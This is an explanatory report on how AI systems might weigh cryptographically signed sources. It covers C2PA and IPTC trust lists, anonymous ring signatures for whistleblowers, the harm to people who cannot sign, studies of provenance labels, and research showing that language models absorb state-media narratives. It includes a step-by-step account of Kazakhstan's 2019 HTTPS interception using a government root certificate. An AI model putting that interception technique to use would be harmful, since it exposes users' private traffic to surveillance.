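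*Go and Link Some Ring Signatures* (2019) demonstrates linkable ring signatures, each of which includes a tag computed from the signer's private key. Two signatures with the same tag come from the same key, but the tag doesn't reveal whose key it is. In some versions the tag also depends on the topic, so readers can count the signers of statements about a spill, for example, without linking them to statements about anything else.

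The tag makes the signer less safe. The company could ask all 200 employees to compute their tags for the topic, and anyone who refused would look guilty. An investigator who seized a private key could also compute its tag and compare it with the memo's. The original ring signatures don't have this weakness.

The tags show how many different keys signed, so somebody must ensure that each key belongs to a different real person. If the chemical company issues the keys, it could create keys for ten invented employees and use them to sign statements that there was no spill. An independent issuer, such as a trade union or a professional body, would make the count more believable. A journalist who has met three employees separately can also confirm that they are three different people, without any new cryptography.

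### What a whistleblower can use in late 2026

Self-signed certificates, one-use certificates and ordinary redaction are available now. For example, a resident with a Pixel 10 could photograph dead fish in the river, and readers could verify that the picture came from a genuine camera app without learning the resident's name. The attacks described earlier could still defeat this check. The resident would also have to check that the file didn't include a location that pointed to their house.

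Anonymous proofs of employment are still at an earlier stage. Paquin has built prototypes of the BBS and zero-knowledge methods, but the BBS prototype uses a toy credential, and existing checking tools can't read the zero-knowledge prototype's output without modification. Awan and Collomosse had to store their location proofs in a custom format because C2PA has no standard one. C2PA also doesn't accept ring signatures as its main signature, because it supports only X.509 certificates for that purpose.

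If the employees already have public keys, the safety manager could still make a ring signature with separate software and send it to a reporter who knows how to check it. Otherwise, the manager has to rely on the reporter to confirm where the manager works and keep their name secret.

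## Who cannot get a trusted credential, and what does its absence cost them?

Many people who are willing to sign under their own names can't produce a signature that checking tools trust. They need either a place on a list or an approved product, and the current lists mainly suit technology companies and established news organisations. The harm to everyone else depends on what an AI system infers from a missing signature. Few sources sign today, so it should infer almost nothing, but that could change as signing spreads.

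### Who admits signers

The C2PA Trust List covers products, so a newspaper or a witness can benefit from it only by using an approved product. According to C2PA's *Harms Modelling*, an assessment of how the standard could hurt people, software before version 2.0 could sign "on behalf of" a person or organisation without being on any trust list. Since version 2.0, software signs only for itself and must be on a trust list. C2PA concedes that this may add barriers for small organisations and individuals who want to sign their own material.

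The World Privacy Forum complained that in July 2025, a month after C2PA's conformance programme for products opened, the public knew very little about the programme's tests or who managed the trust list. This may have improved since. Manufacturers can also add their own restrictions. One camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate upgrade licence.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers rather than products. This is closer to what an AI company would need if it wanted to recognise news organisations. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcaster WDR and Agence France-Presse among the publishers already involved. Under the certificate policy that IPTC updated on 2 November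 2026, a publisher joins in three steps:

1. IPTC confirms certain information about the publisher and issues a "Verified News Publisher Credential", which lasts a year.
2. A certificate authority issues the publisher a signing certificate. This can happen before the first step. IPTC normally accepts certificates from DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo.
3. IPTC adds the certificate to its list if the name on it matches the credential.

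The certificate authority must confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a "supported jurisdiction" and that the person applying is acting for it. IPTC also requires documents showing that the applicant belongs to the publisher's top governing body or has its authorisation.

These are checks of identity and authority. Neither of IPTC's two policies mentions a test of accuracy, editorial independence or willingness to correct mistakes. The credential policy gives as examples of reasons to revoke a credential that the publisher's details are wrong, somebody else is using its keys, or the publisher asks, but it doesn't list publishing falsehoods. This is defensible, since IPTC would otherwise have to judge the quality of journalism around the world. But its website calls the programme's members "trusted news organisations", and an engineer looking for a quality signal could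 easily mistake the member list for one.

Applications are also not currently "open", according to the credential policy, last updated in December 2024. IPTC handles them according to internal priorities, including whether the list already serves the publisher's market and how easily the publisher can prove its identity, which may be easier for IPTC members. Under the November 2026 policy, the requirements are still "potentially restrictive", to keep numbers manageable during an early phase. Readers can therefore infer very little about a publisher from its absence from the list.

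### People and outlets left out

A resident who films dead fish on a ten-year-old phone has no organisation to register and probably no camera app that can sign the video. C2PA's assessment warns that some tools may run only on newer devices or operating systems. It also says signing probably won't work in pirated software, which would exclude some people who can't afford a licence.

An outlet that a government has shut down may have no valid registration at home. It could register in the country where its editors now live, if the certificate authorities support that country. This seems workable for an established newsroom in exile. It is much riskier for an outlet whose staff still work secretly in its home country, because someone has to give IPTC a name and supporting documents.

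Small publishers face more ordinary obstacles. *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a presentation by Castellanos Rivadeneira for WITNESS, lists the cost of certificates and the technical difficulty of getting one. Sharing a certificate through a web-hosting company would reduce both, but IPTC reasonably doesn't accept a certificate that a vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would make all the vendor's customers verified publishers. A local newspaper with two reporters therefore needs its own certificate and someone to look after the key.

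A certificate may not help much even then. Castellanos Rivadeneira gives the example of La Sandía, an unknown outlet. Its signature proves that La Sandía published something, but this means little to readers who have never heard of it. The BBC's signature is valuable because people already have an opinion of the BBC. An unknown outlet could use its key to build a record, but that takes years.

The presentation also gives algorithmic ranking as an example of harm. Creators might have to add particular metadata to their work just to be visible in a feed, which would make a supposedly voluntary technology a condition of taking part in public life. Ranking signed pages higher in AI search would be a clear case of this.

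Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, count 38 potential harms in the current C2PA assessment, which drew on consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. They think it is too early to tell whether C2PA will really prioritize addressing these harms over commercial pressures. WITNESS has proposed an independent body that could recommend revoking certificates when a product complies with the standard but violates human rights. This would help people endangered by signed products, but it wouldn't add anyone to a trust list.

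AI answers probably already cite exiled and minority outlets rarely. In Yang's study, 20 outlets received two-thirds of the news citations from OpenAI's models. To find out whether a preference for signed sources makes this worse, researchers could ask chatbots about events in a country with a large exiled press and compare how often those outlets appear with and without the preference.

### What a missing signature shows

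C2PA gives conflicting advice about unsigned material. Its deployment guide recommends caution with content that lacks credentials, while its *Harms Modelling* says that missing credentials don't make content untrustworthy and that some creators have legitimate reasons not to use them. The World Privacy Forum concludes that under C2PA's trust model, the lack of a signed record does count against content. Each position is right in some circumstances, and a short calculation shows which circumstances those are.

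Let *a* be the share of authentic items that carry a valid signature, and *b* the share of fakes that do. "Authentic" here means that an item really comes from its apparent source, which doesn't make its contents true. The likelihood ratio for finding a signature is

*a* / *b*

and the ratio for finding none is

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

If authentic items are more likely than fakes to have a signature, the first ratio is above 1 and the second must be below 1. So anyone who counts a signature as evidence that an item is authentic must, to be consistent, count a missing signature as at least some evidence that it isn't. But the two effects can differ greatly in size, as these invented figures show.

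| Situation | *a* | *b* | Ratio if signed | Ratio if unsigned | Unsigned item that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone signs | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.98 | 49.5% |
| Most authentic sources sign | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.11 | 9.5% |
| Sources who dare not sign | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 49.2% |

A signature is about equally strong evidence in the first two rows, but a missing signature is strong evidence in the second row and almost none in the first. The first row is closer to the web of 2026, where most honest pages have no signature.

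The calculation also limits the penalty for a missing signature. Since 1 − *b* can't be more than 1, the ratio for a missing signature can't be lower than 1 − *a*. If only 5% of honest sources of some kind sign their work, a missing signature can't justify cutting the odds by more than 5%, however often forgers sign. An AI company could therefore work out the largest reasonable penalty just by estimating what share of honest sources in that position sign.

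A system can misjudge unsigned sources if it applies one average penalty to all of them. Suppose most publishers sign, and the system applies the ratio from the second row to the leaked memo. Its estimate for the memo drops from 50% to 9.5%, but the right figure for a frightened insider is about 49%. The same drop could be reasonable for an unsigned picture that supposedly comes from a news agency. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the apparent source could have signed, given its equipment, money, legal position and safety.

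Forgers would respond by posing as people who can't sign. Penalizing missing signatures more heavily wouldn't solve this problem, because honest people in that group don't sign either, so a missing signature does almost nothing to distinguish them from forgers. If hoaxers start producing fake leaks, the system should lower its starting estimate of how likely any supposed leak is to be genuine and look harder for independent evidence.

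The share *a* should count only signatures that survive until the AI system reads the file, because many uploads strip them out. If half the signed files in the second row lose their signatures, *a* falls to 0.45 and *b* to 0.025, and the ratio for a missing signature rises from 0.11 to 0.56. A crawler should therefore count a missing signature much less heavily against a picture on a social network than against one on the website of a publisher that always signs.

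As more sources sign, those who can't will look more suspicious even if they do nothing differently. C2PA says in its assessment that its warning about missing credentials may matter most once adoption is wide. It also worries that if judges and jurors get used to forensic proof, they may ask human rights activists to authenticate their footage more often, which some activists won't have the means to do.

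### Why a ranking bonus is also a penalty

In a ranked list, rewarding signed pages has the same effect on the order as punishing unsigned ones. Adding λ to the score of every signed page gives the same order as subtracting λ from every unsigned page, because the gaps between the scores are identical. An AI company that promises only to reward signed pages can therefore still push unsigned ones down the list. In the earlier example, the memo's score stayed at 0.80, but the memo fell from first place to sixth.

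The bonus for signed pages can push the unsigned memo below the five-page cut-off even when a missing signature is almost worthless as evidence. In the first row of the table, the system has good reason to be more confident that a signed page is authentic, but hardly any reason to doubt an unsigned one.

A bonus for signed sources does much less damage when it only decides between versions of the same document. If a search finds a company's signed denial and an altered copy of it, putting the signed version first disadvantages only the person who altered the copy.

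### How readers respond to provenance labels

Experiments on people can help predict what would happen if chatbots put a badge beside signed sources. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with 595 social media users in the US and UK. Participants rated pictures and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with a button that opened each item's history. The researchers took most of the items from the fact-checking site Snopes and wrote plausible histories for them.

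Trust and perceived accuracy tended to fall once people could see the histories, especially for images that combined several originals. Feng reports that this usually made people's judgments more accurate, but in a minority of cases it made them less accurate, often because people had come to doubt a picture that wasn't misleading.

Some histories were marked "incomplete", as happens when someone edits a picture with a program that doesn't support the standard. People who saw this label generally trusted the item less than people who saw the same item with a complete history. The researchers deliberately left the labels unexplained, since platforms seldom explain theirs. Participants seem to have mistaken an incomplete history for a sign that something was wrong with the picture itself. The same mistake would hurt a witness whose old software doesn't support the standard.

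A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw three articles from a highly trusted outlet, such as the BBC, and three from a less trusted one, such as *The Sun*. The pictures had either no label, a Content Credentials logo, a short label with details such as the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had verified and edited the picture.

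| Label | Change in trust in the outlet (7-point scale) | Change in perceived credibility of its pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 |

Trust averaged about 3.9 without a label, so the full panel made a noticeable difference. The logo alone did little, and it didn't raise trust at all in the US. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than others.

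The two studies are compatible because trust falls when a record reveals a problem and rises when the record looks in order. Feng and colleagues used many misleading pictures and some damaged records, while Trattner and colleagues used ordinary news pictures with complete labels.

However, Trattner and colleagues didn't show that the extra trust was deserved. When they couldn't find some of the details for a label, they supplied their own, and they described the edits with standard placeholder text. Readers couldn't have known this, and their trust still rose. The researchers also excluded Norway's least trusted outlet because it had a history of spreading misinformation, so the study can't show whether a label would also raise trust in such an outlet. The labels were unusually prominent, and all six outlets were well established. A little-known community newspaper might gain less, as Castellanos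 Rivadeneira's example suggests.

### How labels change belief in unlabelled material

For people without credentials, the more important question is how labels on other people's work affect their own. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied this with fact-checking labels in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one experiment, 1,568 Americans said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, a second saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those labels plus "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines.

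When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, people's willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. Many assumed that somebody had checked these headlines and found them true. The researchers' mathematical model predicted this effect, and also predicted that adding "TRUE" stamps would remove it, because people would then know that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

Adding "TRUE" stamps raised willingness to share stamped true headlines from about 41% to 46%, but lowered it to about 35% for unstamped true headlines. By the earlier calculation, a missing stamp should have changed nothing, because a quarter of the true headlines and a quarter of the false ones had no stamp, giving a ratio of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. Participants were less willing to share unstamped headlines even though the researchers had told them that unchecked headlines would be unlabelled. Willingness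 to share isn't the same as belief, and a headline may simply look less attractive beside one stamped "TRUE". But an honest local newspaper without a badge is in a fairly similar position when it is listed among sources that have one.

More recent experiments have tested labels that mark images as AI-generated. Unlike a signature badge, such a label is a reason for doubt, so its absence is reassuring. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labelling three of these made people less likely to believe that the labelled events had happened. It also made the unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large.

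Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge the claims in 24 posts. Half the images were AI-generated, and each kind of image accompanied both true and false claims. This design separates the authenticity of an image from the truth of the claim beside it, which a signature can also lead people to confuse.

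When labels were used, people were better at rejecting false claims that came with AI images. But they also believed fewer true claims illustrated with AI images and more false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Similarly, a signed photograph could make people more likely to believe a false press release.

The evidence for these side effects is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that, in two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic, in line with Pawelczyk and colleagues. *It Works When It Works*, also based on two experiments, reports only limited evidence of this for political images, and no effect of labels on whether people thought the images were accurate. The effect on unlabelled material probably depends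 on the label's design and on what people think a missing label means.

A direct test of signature badges would be better. Trattner and colleagues didn't examine whether seeing a badge on one outlet's pictures lowered trust in an outlet without one. But many of their participants saw labels on one outlet and none on the other, and the researchers have shared their data, so somebody could look for this effect without a new experiment.

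## What if a state controls the signing authority or the signed outlet?

Some people who can't get a trusted credential live under governments that easily could. A government can abuse signing by running a certificate authority that issues certificates in other people's names, passing laws that decide who may sign, or owning an outlet that signs everything correctly in its own name. Removing an authority from trust lists keeps its false certificates from being accepted, but does nothing about a state broadcaster whose certificate is genuine.

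### A state that runs the certificate authority

Kazakhstan has used a certificate authority to intercept its citizens' web traffic. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) traces the plan to November 2015, when a change in the law required internet providers to adopt a "national security certificate" that would let the government decrypt foreign traffic. The government also asked Mozilla to add its root certificate to the list of those that Firefox accepts without another authority's endorsement. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared that the government would use the certificate for interception.

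On 17 July 2019, the government had internet providers tell their customers to install the root certificate themselves, on every phone and computer. For a customer who did so, interception worked like this:

1. The customer's browser asks for a secure connection to Facebook.
2. Equipment in the network of Kazakhtelecom, the state-owned provider, answers in Facebook's place. It presents a certificate in Facebook's name, signed by the government's authority.
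3. The browser follows the chain to the government's root certificate, which the customer has installed, and accepts the connection.
4. The equipment decrypts the traffic, which it can then read or change, and passes it on to Facebook.

The interception ran on and off for 21 days. It targeted 37 of the 10,000 most popular websites, including 20 Google services and seven connected with Facebook. The researchers tested 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan and detected interception on 7% of them when connecting from North America and 24% from inside the country. They saw no changes to the pages, which suggests the aim was surveillance, but they couldn't rule out selective changes. People who hadn't installed the certificate couldn't open most of the affected sites.

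According to EFF, a US digital rights group, the government called the programme a successful pilot for countering foreign security threats. The government had already switched the system off before browser makers acted. On 21 August, *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (Whalley, 2019) announced that Chrome would block the certificate without users having to do anything. Firefox and Safari blocked it too. In December 2020, providers in Kazakhstan again demanded a government certificate, and this time Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft all blocked it (Erwin and Wilson, 2020, *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*). The government later generated a new version, and Wilson asked for Firefox to block that as well (*Add another regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL*).

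A state could misuse signed articles in much the same way. Suppose a government owns the chemical company and also runs a certificate authority. The authority issues a certificate in the name of the local newspaper that reported the spill, and the government uses it to sign a false retraction. Any AI system that trusts this authority would attribute the retraction to the newspaper. The retraction could fool a checker anywhere in the world, whereas the interception in Kazakhstan only worked on traffic passing through particular parts of one company's network.

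One bad authority is enough, because any authority on an ordinary trust list can vouch for any name. If a list has 100 authorities, and each independently has a 1% chance of issuing a false certificate in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An honest authority can also be compromised. In 2011, an attacker broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar and created a false certificate for Google, which an internet provider in Iran used to intercept connections.

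A trust list therefore needs someone who can remove an authority quickly. On the web, a few companies have this power, and people in Kazakhstan benefited from it. For signed articles and pictures, the organisations that maintain the lists and the AI companies that decide which lists to use would have it. But the same companies could remove an authority that exiled newspapers depend on, perhaps because a government with a large market asked them to.

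### The EU dispute over browsers' power

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) gives governments more control over signing authorities. It requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which identify the organisation behind a website, and to display that identity information. National authorities in the EU approve the issuers. Under Article 45a, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024), a browser maker may act against particular certificates only if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or loss of integrity. It must notify the European Commission, the national supervisory body and the issuer. The supervisory body then decides whether to withdraw the certificate, and may ask the browser maker to end its measures.

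Opponents feared that this would disable the safeguard that had worked in Kazakhstan. During the negotiations, Mozilla argued that browsers would have to trust issuers chosen by governments, with no way to remove those that misbehaved. It contrasted this with its own process, which lets anyone comment on a proposed authority through a public mailing list. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that the law could hold back web security for decades. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023), 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries signed a letter of protest. They pointed out that a mistake or deliberate abuse by one member state would affect citizens in all the others.

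Supporters replied that browser makers had too much power and were accountable to nobody. Some browser makers also issue certificates, so they set the rules for their competitors. ESD (2023), a group of European certificate issuers, defended the law and noted that Mozilla was the only browser maker to have signed an industry statement against it. In a statement published with the text adopted by the European Parliament (2024), the Commission said that browsers have to support the certificates only to display who owns a website. Dikshit (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, records that some participants in the debate dismissed the critics' arguments as disinformation.

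The practical change may be smaller than either side suggested. Bozho, in *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, counted 146 certificates of EU-approved authorities and found that at least one major trust list already included 115 of them. Callan and Soroko (2025), in *Root Causes 539*, describe a proposal by engineers to use an ordinary certificate to secure the connection and a separate one to supply the organisation's name. If browsers keep full control over the ordinary certificates, a government can't use the separate ones to intercept traffic.

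This compromise wouldn't help much with signed news, because someone forging the newspaper's retraction needs only a false name. For an AI system, the right to reject a certificate that misidentifies a publisher matters more than the right to protect a connection.

The EU's detailed rules in *eIDAS* (2025) don't apply until 6 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how supervisory bodies will handle a serious complaint. Bitkom (2025), a German technology industry association, had asked the Commission to state that issuers of certain qualified certificates don't need to join the browsers' own approval programmes.

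The supporters' complaint about unaccountable companies is fair, and EU governments are subject to courts and elections. But Bozho expects other jurisdictions to copy the law. If Kazakhstan had a version of Article 45a and could enforce it, a Kazakh agency would decide whether browsers could keep blocking the Kazakh government's certificate. It would be safer to give issuers a right of appeal but keep a suspect issuer off the list until its appeal is over.

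### A state that decides who may sign

A government doesn't have to forge certificates if it can control who gets them. China already has several rules it could use for this. Its rules on internet news services have required a licence to publish news online since 2017, and its Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to verify users' real identities. Since September 2025, its labelling measures have required AI services to embed metadata identifying the provider in the files they generate. None of these rules requires journalists to sign their work, and labelling AI-generated material is a reasonable aim that many democracies share. But a government with such rules could order certificate authorities to serve only licensed outlets and registered users.

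Keeping publisher lists outside such a country wouldn't completely avoid the problem. IPTC's list, for example, admits only registered organisations, so a government could make it harder for a critical newspaper to renew its certificate by cancelling the newspaper's registration.

An AI system shouldn't penalize outlets that such a law excludes. By the earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio for a missing signature can't be lower than the share of authentic items that go unsigned. For critics who can't get a certificate, that share is 100%, so a missing signature is no reason to doubt that their work is authentic.

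A system should also be careful when the licensed outlets agree. Suppose ten of them report that there was no spill, and that each would lose its licence for contradicting the official account. Each might publish this report with a probability of 0.95 if it is true and 0.90 if it is false. Even if they decide separately, all ten reports together multiply the odds by only

(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7

If a system assumed the outlets were free to disagree and gave each of the ten reports a likelihood ratio of 3, it would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. These invented numbers illustrate how a licensing law can make signed reports nearly worthless as confirmation while every signature remains valid.

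### State media in training data

A state-controlled outlet that signs its own articles is using signatures as intended, and a publisher list that checks only identity would have little reason to refuse it. The signature helps readers somewhat by making it harder for the outlet to disown or quietly rewrite what it published. A government's own news agency may also be the best source for what that government claims. Problems arise when an AI system treats the signature as a reason to believe the claim, or learns the claim but not who made it.

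The best evidence on how models absorb state media comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). Five of its six studies are about China.

The first study looked for state-written material in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. It compared the collection's Chinese pages with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles. That was 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with such matches ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

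Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised this material. The researchers gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

The third study tested cause and effect by giving Llama 2, an open model, additional training on different sets of Chinese documents. Training on 6,400 government-scripted articles made the model's answers to questions in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China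 a democratic country.

The next two studies asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they did so about half the time, as they would by guessing. The fifth study found the same pattern in real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, with another AI model judging the answers.

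The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the media were less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each of the six studies could have other explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The main experiments used models that are now old, but the researchers replicated the memorisation, language and cross-country results with the newest models available at publication.

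Only 12% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a label or signature on the original outlet would probably not reach most copies. A language model also doesn't store a signature with each thing it learns. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering, because the government's message ends up looking like neutral information.

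### State media in citations and search results

Chatbots that search the web at least show some of their sources. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared how often AI systems cite news outlets with how much web traffic those outlets get. When asked mostly English questions, none of the five systems, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, favoured state-controlled outlets. Copilot cited them less than their traffic would predict.

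When people asked about news in their own country's language, however, AI systems across 16 countries cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. In the table, 1 means outlets received the share of citations their traffic would predict.

| Country | Citations to the country's outlets | State-controlled outlets | Comparable commercial outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
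| Russia | 1,037 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 689 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| Türkiye | 74 | 2.13 | 0.90 |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 1.51 |
| All 16 countries | 2,961 | 1.01 | 0.61 |

Overall, state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the share of citations their traffic predicted. The gap arose because comparable commercial outlets received much less. Russia and China supplied over half the citations, and Vietnam's high figure is based on only 16 citations to state-controlled outlets. When the study gave each country equal weight, the tendency to cite state-controlled outlets more than their traffic predicted wasn't statistically significant. The study presents its findings on AI citations as hypotheses for further research.

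The language of the question made a clearer difference. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English. A Russian query finds more Russian pages, and censorship may have left fewer independent ones, so the difference could arise even if the AI system had no preference for governments.

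Independent outlets may also be making themselves harder to find. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, from web data that developers use to train language models. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English articles in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent change happened because independent broadcasters blocked the crawlers that collect the data, while controlled outlets mostly stayed available.

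The 93% is a share of state media, which made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025. State media's share is much higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Controlled outlets accounted for nearly 60% of the state media pages in each of these two languages.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves state media. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. For example, they asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English who Crimea belongs to. They gave the models passages from the state media of the country whose language they were using. The models' answers shifted towards that country's claims, most of all when the passages came from articles the country had published in English for foreign readers.

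Giving the models passages from all the countries involved made their answers more consistent between languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of accuracy. Combining rival governments' claims doesn't necessarily produce the truth, although Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for territorial disputes. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more skeptical. The passages were all genuine, so every outlet could have signed its work without changing the result.

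### Where good sources are scarce

Chatbots are most likely to repeat state propaganda when no reliable source has covered the subject. In April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 questions based on false claims from Pravda, a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. NewsGuard had reported in March that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers.

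All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions that closely matched its stories, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because they found little else, not because Russia had successfully manipulated the models. They call this shortage of sources a data void. Their study was small, and they couldn't rule out other explanations. A government can also create a data void deliberately by silencing local reporters.

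The effect of favouring signed sources would depend on who had signed. Suppose a chatbot reads five pages, but only three address the question: two unsigned propaganda pages and an unsigned post by a local witness. A ranking bonus for signatures would not lift the witness's post above the propaganda, and it might push irrelevant signed pages above all three. A strict filter would remove all three, so the chatbot would have to report that it found no reliable source. That is better than repeating the propaganda, but it also leaves out the witness's account.

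If a state news agency signs its work and the witness doesn't, favouring signatures makes matters worse by promoting the agency's account over the witness's. A filter that removes unsigned sources would leave only the agency. A ranking bonus would put the agency first, and a label marking its passage as signed could strengthen a model's existing tendency to favour government sources. Favouring signatures helps only if a reliable publisher has covered the story and signed its article.

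The researchers suggest warning people when a search returns little reliable material, and supporting journalism that fills the gaps. A chatbot could similarly state that its only sources are a government outlet and an unverified witness, and describe what each claims.

### Competing lists, ownership labels and public logs

If AI companies used several trust lists from organisations in different countries, a government would find it harder to control them all. A company could drop a list that a government controlled and still recognise publishers on the others. However, a government can pass a law that makes one list compulsory. EFF also warned that Kazakhstan might push people towards a browser that didn't block its certificate, and a government could similarly push people towards a chatbot that accepted its list.

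List maintainers could also limit each authority to publishers in its own country, so that Kazakhstan's authority couldn't vouch for a German newspaper. Sundara Raman and colleagues note that researchers have proposed limits on web authorities, but none has been widely adopted. A country limit wouldn't protect independent newspapers in Kazakhstan, which probably face the greatest risk.

Ownership labels address a different problem. They can show that ten outlets answer to the same government, so a model could count their agreement as roughly one source. But deciding which outlets a government controls takes judgment. State Media Monitor, the database behind the figures from Carragher and from Li and colleagues, moved the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled in 2025. The agency oversees Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. A bare "state-controlled" label would therefore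 put Radio Free Asia's reports about Xinjiang in the same category as those of China's state news agency. A better label would identify the government and how it exercises control, so that the model could consider whether that government has an interest in the question.

Labels attached to websites would miss most of the copied text that Waight and colleagues found. Developers could look for copies by comparing web pages with known state media articles, as the researchers did, but this would often miss paraphrases.

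Public logs are the most direct defence against false certificates. Chrome already requires authorities on its list to record website certificates in a public log, where anyone can look for suspicious ones. This wouldn't have prevented the interception in Kazakhstan, because people installed the root certificate themselves. But if an AI system accepted only logged publisher certificates, the local newspaper could set up an alert to learn if somebody had obtained one in its name. The log should leave out certificates for anonymous signers, since a public record could help an investigator identify the signers.

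## What rules have been proposed for AI systems, and how do they handle hard cases?

An AI company that can reliably check who signed a document still has to decide how much the signature should count. It could rank signed material first, rank accredited outlets first, weigh sources by their track record on the topic, use signatures only to settle who said something, or treat a signature as one piece of evidence whose weight varies. The first two rules are the easiest to build but also the most likely to hide an anonymously leaked memo.

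### Signed material first

The best argument for this rule is that a ranking bonus would give publishers a reason to start signing. They have little reason to sign while nobody rewards it, and AI systems gain little from signatures until more publishers sign. C2PA's advice to treat content without credentials cautiously is somewhat similar to this rule.

WITNESS set out the main objection in a December 2021 post, before C2PA released the first version of its standard. Gregory and a co-author wrote that provenance tools should be "signals towards trust, not a confirmation that you should believe something". They wanted signing to remain optional and urged people to resist any legal or practical requirement to sign in order to be trusted or visible. Ranking signed sources higher can make signing a practical requirement even if no law demands it.

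Supporters could limit the bonus to fields where almost every honest source can sign, such as news agency photography. This would protect most witnesses and leakers, but it would give up much of the incentive that made the rule attractive.

### Accredited outlets first

Accreditors can examine how an outlet works, which a signature can't show. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, developed the Journalism Trust Initiative with more than 130 experts. Independent auditors check outlets against its standards for transparency, ethics and editorial independence. In 2025, over 190 outlets joined RSF in asking technology companies to give certified outlets priority in search results, news feeds and recommendations, according to its *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants*. Their letter doesn't mention chatbots, but if a search engine favoured certified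 outlets, a chatbot that relied on its rankings would too.

The outlets that signed the letter would benefit from what they asked for, but they aren't all large or wealthy. They include Agence France-Presse, a community radio station in Namibia and the Belarusian Association of Journalists. Reporters Without Borders counts more than 2,600 news organisations in 135 countries that use the standard, though an organisation can use it without having passed an audit.

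Another complaint in the letter is that false stories carry the names and logos of outlets that never published them. Accreditation alone can't prevent this, so a system that favored certified outlets would still need signatures or another way to check who published a story.

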